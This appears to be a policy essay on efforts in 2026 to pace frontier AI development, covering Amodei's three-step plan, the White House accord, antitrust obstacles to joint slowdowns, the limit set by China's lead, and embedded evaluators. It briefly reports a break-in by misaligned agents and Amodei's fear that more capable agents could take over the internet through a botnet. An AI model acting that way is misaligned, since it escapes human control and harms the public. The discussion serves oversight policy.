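Most objections to data centers have little to do with how fast AI developers work. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned harm to the environment and 15% mentioned their quality of life. Concern about AI's effect on the environment grew over the year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Legislatures can address these complaints with rules on water, noise and electricity bills, but a developer that follows these rules will still earn more by releasing its model first.

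In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety, seven on data centers' energy and water use, and 13 more on AI, including one that bars employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline workers. These laws respond to real complaints, but the two that relate most directly to the dangers of rushing AI development, which cover evaluators and auditors, were a small part of the package.

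A mandatory review with the power to delay a model would answer the public's concern about control more directly than a ban on data centers. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, most people thought AI was developing too fast and wanted the government to keep it under human control. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, found that voters felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. He opposes a ban on data centers because some places want the investment.

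Politicians nevertheless have more reason to offer a ban on data centers than to fund good model testing. Neighbors will remember at the next election that a governor stopped a data center, whereas voters will never know about any disaster that the testing prevented.

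## Attempts by rival companies to slow down together

Unless Congress passes a law that slows every developer at once, the companies can still try to slow down by agreement. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the American government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signers wrote that no company could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

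Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had helped shape the petition's wording and that he had talked to the White House about the need for a slower pace. He also said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

### Amodei's essay and its reception

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up, without halting training or technical progress. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors. His second was the break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

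Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models are capable enough to study, and he believes that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Each developer gives a team of outsiders the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
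- **Coordination among democracies:** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
- **Coordination with authoritarian governments:** The United States and its allies seek agreements with China and others, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It offered evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Evaluators could catch careless work, and by following internal research they could also shorten the delay that makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

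For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his comparison with Cold War treaties, which capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

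Leading figures at three rival companies supported Dario Amodei within nine hours, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of their replies gave a figure for how much any company would slow down.

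Altman also differed from Amodei on whether legislation or an antitrust exemption had to come first. He welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for either before working on safety. President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown.

### The White House accord

The administration preferred voluntary arrangements that it could announce itself. In August, it had agreed with the leading companies on a framework for reviewing frontier models but did not plan to publish the text, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The public could not see which models the framework covered or what would trigger a review.

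On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". The vice president praised the choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The one-page accord has four layers: controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board, according to Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", meaning it carries no penalties, and it sets no limit on the speed of AI development. It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, which leaves room for stricter rules.

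*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord covers much of the first step of Amodei's plan but leaves out the limits on progress in the second. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment, a small penalty compared with the reward for releasing a better model first. But if the audits are honest and their results become public, they could make a later limit on speed easier to enforce.

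### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

If the three bakeries in a town agree to bake half as much bread, the price of a loaf goes up, and their customers lose more than the bakeries gain. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade in this way. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm.

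In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) discusses a scheme in which developers tell each other when a model fails a safety threshold and then all stop work on that type of model. He thinks this might be the most useful safety measure, but a court could easily see it as a restriction on output, which is one of the main things the Sherman Act exists to prevent.

An agreement to slow down could harm customers. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of capability falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, if an agreement stopped the decline for six months, customers would end up paying about 3.6 times what they would otherwise have paid. Amodei's plan would probably do much less harm, because developers could keep making existing capabilities cheaper while they held back more powerful ones.

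Under antitrust law, a developer may be unable to defend a joint pause just by showing that it made a catastrophe less likely. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges, but the Court held that believing competition is itself harmful cannot justify restraining it.

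A company that slows down on its own does not break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because the offense requires an agreement. It can be hard to tell, though, whether a company is acting on its own. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting that rival. Felstead notes that the promise to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision, but that the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance, which would create an agreement between them.

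On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Endorsing an essay is thin evidence of an agreement, and the clearest joint commitment on the day of the essay concerned embedded evaluators, who do not by themselves reduce any company's output. Still, the risk of such suits might lead a company's lawyers to advise it to say nothing.

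The companies are cautious because customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. If a court found that an agreement had raised Anthropic's prices by 10%, customers would have overpaid by about $1.5 billion of the company's $17.0 billion in revenue from July through September. Anthropic could then owe them $4.6 billion for that quarter alone. The threat of such a suit can stop companies from cooperating even in ways a court would allow.

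### What a waiver or official guidance would change

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors legally discuss safety. Officials would have to permit the talks but not join them. Permission to discuss safety would not let the companies agree to hold back a product. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader request, in which AI companies asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

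Several legal tools could help, and they protect companies to different degrees:

| Tool | Who provides it | What it could do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Say whether the department would challenge one proposed agreement | Suits by customers |
| New guidelines on cooperation between competitors | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | Explain which kinds of safety work the agencies accept | Suits by customers, and the agencies can change their minds |
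| Wider protection for joint research | Congress | Let companies pause over a specific danger for a limited time, with damages limited to actual losses | Courts would still judge each pause by the rule of reason |
| Exemption for sharing information on dangers | Congress | Protect companies that warn each other, as a 2015 law does for cyberattacks | Agreements to pause |

An existing law on joint research offers some protection, but Felstead points out that it excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress would have to change that before the law could cover a pause. Senators had tried earlier in 2026 to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defense bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

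Guidance from the antitrust agencies would be quicker. The agencies issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They were working on a new version by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission, voted against the withdrawal. But he has since doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

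In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needed special protection. The most common answer in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that companies need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. One expert said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. A third thought developers had shown they could not be relied on to put safety first, and wanted regulation in advance instead of cooperation.

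One member of the panel also cited the engineers' case and warned officials against accepting harm to competition in exchange for other benefits. If that reading of the law is right, guidance can protect joint tests, shared warnings and common standards, but probably not an agreement to stop building. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. This supports Altman's view that much of the work can start now, but whether companies could legally agree to slow down remains in doubt.

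An American antitrust waiver would not exempt companies from European competition law. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and Constantin notes that its only comparable safe harbor for standards that competitors agree on covers sustainability.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Many critics think the companies want protection from competitors. The Trump administration called the request for an exemption "moat-digging", after the business term for an advantage that rivals can't overcome. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, although they too think properly structured safety talks can go ahead.

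Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei means what he says. But Karpf objects that every part of the plan helps Anthropic, which was leading the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and that Anthropic can revise the plan whenever it becomes inconvenient. He notes that the government would require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

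Rules can favor large companies even if nobody intends them to. If audits cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its annualized third-quarter revenue on them, while a startup with $200 million in annual revenue would spend 25%. Regulators can avoid most of this disparity by applying the rules only to developers that spend very large sums on training, since a startup with a modest model has little need for the audits.

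Amodei's later proposals are harder to explain as self-protection. In his November essay, he opposed broad preemption of state laws and argued that obeying a federal safety law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. A company that only wanted to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite. But Amodei could be sincere and still prefer rules that suit Anthropic, which may find it easy to support strict liability rules for rivals that it considers more careless.

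### Whether a company could slow down alone

On the night Amodei published his essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down immediately, without the federal government's help. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

His test doesn't distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a company that wants everyone to slow down loses by going first, so both kinds would refuse. Less damaging steps are more revealing, because a company that was only pretending to want a slowdown would have little reason to let outsiders read its internal research.

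Companies also have more freedom to slow down than some of them suggest. OpenAI paused its training after the break-in without asking anyone, and Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A company with Anthropic's cash can afford a short pause over a specific danger, but a slowdown of a year or more is much harder because the company has compute contracts that it can pay for only by growing.

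Antitrust lawyers tell their clients never to promise to slow down if their rivals do, though such a promise would seem to be the obvious compromise. A company would give up nothing unless its rivals accepted, and the offer would show who was refusing. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, which had used a call with stock analysts to offer its only rival an end to their price war. The commission treated the offer as an illegal invitation to collude, although the rival had not agreed to anything. An antitrust waiver would be most useful here, since it could let a developer make a conditional promise in public.

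### How much time China leaves

Sacks and others in Silicon Valley also argue that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei accepts that this limits his plan. He wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese developers, those developers will pull ahead and endanger national security.

The limit is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let *L* be the American lead, in months of work at the usual American pace. Let *k* be the speed of Chinese developers as a fraction of that pace. Over *T* months, American developers can fall behind their own schedule by at most

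*D* = *L* + (1 − *k*) × *T*

before the Chinese developers draw level. Suppose the lead is six months and Chinese developers work at the usual American pace, so *k* is 1. American companies can then give up six months of progress in total. They can use up those months in one long pause or spread them over several years, but they get no more of them. If a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers to three-quarters of the American pace, the allowance over two years doubles to twelve months.

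Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but the best Chinese models are only months behind the leading American ones. The plan therefore needs either an agreement with China or a way to slow Chinese developers down. This is why Amodei combines pacing with export controls on chips. Mowshowitz lists three bills that he supports, including the Chip Security Act. American companies may also be able to slow down more than the formula allows, because Chinese developers learn from their products. If those developers have less to copy, they may slow down too.

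Some safety researchers want to go much further than slowing down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and preserve access to today's safe applications. This would remove the problem of the lead if China signed and inspectors could detect cheating. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He welcomed a smaller step, the hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting incidents.

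### Who would check the companies

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that the supervisors are there because the law requires it, and banks that defy them face severe fines. He expects evaluators whom a company invites to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

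Pay is a large part of Karpf's argument. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that has a good reason to apply for a job there, and so to avoid writing a harsh report. Most of the money to match those salaries would come from people who have invested in the companies being evaluated. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

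The accord leaves the same question open for its independent audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such audits, so she would gain from stricter standards, but her question is fair. California has begun to answer it with a plan to certify evaluators.

METR's record is better than Karpf's argument would lead one to expect. Its report on the Hugging Face break-in was unflattering to OpenAI. But OpenAI had already disclosed the incident, and an evaluator's job is harder when it finds something the company wants to keep quiet. Evaluators would be more independent if a public body paid them from a fee on all developers and companies could not dismiss them. They would also need a legal right to publish, because Anthropic can withdraw any right to publish that it grants.

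### More competitors or a calmer race

People who worry about concentrated power generally want more AI companies and want regulators to be suspicious when the existing ones cooperate. But in models of AI races by Armstrong, Bueno de Mesquita, Gan and their colleagues, adding competitors usually makes the race more dangerous, although Polborn found conditions in which it does not. Breaking up the leading companies could therefore spread power more widely but increase the risk of a catastrophe. An exemption that lets them coordinate could reduce that risk but let a few executives decide how fast everyone gets a technology that affects the whole country.

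A public rule that binds every developer would avoid much of this conflict, because each company could comply without an agreement with its rivals or an exemption. New companies could enter the market but could not win by being less careful than the others. In the November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would make developers assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and set a pace for the frontier as a whole. Such a law would make his antitrust waiver mostly unnecessary once it passed.

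Whether the speed limit protects the leaders would depend on its design. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If the law makes both work at half speed, the follower stays equally far behind and now needs a year to reach the leader's present level. If the law instead slows only the most advanced models to half speed and lets everyone else work at full speed, the follower catches up in a year. The frontier then moves more slowly, and the industry becomes less concentrated. The design a company prefers would also be a better test of its motives than the dare from Sacks, because a leader that wanted only to protect its position would oppose the second one.

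Companies would still compete under such a law. Airlines compete on fares and routes but are not allowed to save money by skipping inspections. Nick Reese, who directed policy on emerging technology at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Associated Press that AI companies could come to measure success as airlines do, by being on time and not crashing. Developers could likewise compete to make a permitted level of capability cheaper and more reliable, which is what most customers already pay for.

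A regulator that limits the speed of AI development might set the limit too low and delay useful medicines, or leave the decision to experts who hope to work for the companies later. Many voters also distrust the government to regulate AI, especially when the other party is in power. But courts can review a public limit and voters can replace the people who set it, and neither is possible when a handful of companies agree on a speed in private.

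Until Congress acts, officials could allow the companies to hold limited talks, provided that officials attend the meetings, publish the minutes, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and admit smaller developers and outside researchers. One of the Chamber's experts suggested a standards body, which could work in much the same way. Neither arrangement would authorize a pause, but the companies could use either one to work out how to measure the pace of development, and any later law would need such a measure.

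### What the companies have done since September

The clearest progress is on embedded evaluators. Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with them, two months after he promised it would. OpenAI made the same promise on the day his essay was published.

OpenAI's delayed stock market listing is weaker evidence of restraint. Altman said in September that the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. But OpenAI had already said in June that it might wait. By the end of September it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. It later lowered that target, so a public offering might have been difficult too. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November.

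Companies have continued to release new models. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented several products, including a personal assistant that works more independently. In November it announced two models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Anthropic followed with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These releases break no promise, because Amodei never proposed to stop them. They are also weak evidence of pace, since a developer could release models more often while each one improved less.

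Better evidence comes from METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published in November. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Using figures OpenAI had just released, METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual relationship between compute and loss would have suggested that the decline would slow.

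This evidence covers only one company, and most of the period came before Amodei's essay, so it cannot show whether OpenAI changed course afterwards. It supports his claim that progress had sped up sharply. It also indicates how much pacing would involve, because a developer could halve that rate of improvement and still improve more than three times as fast as it did before 2026.
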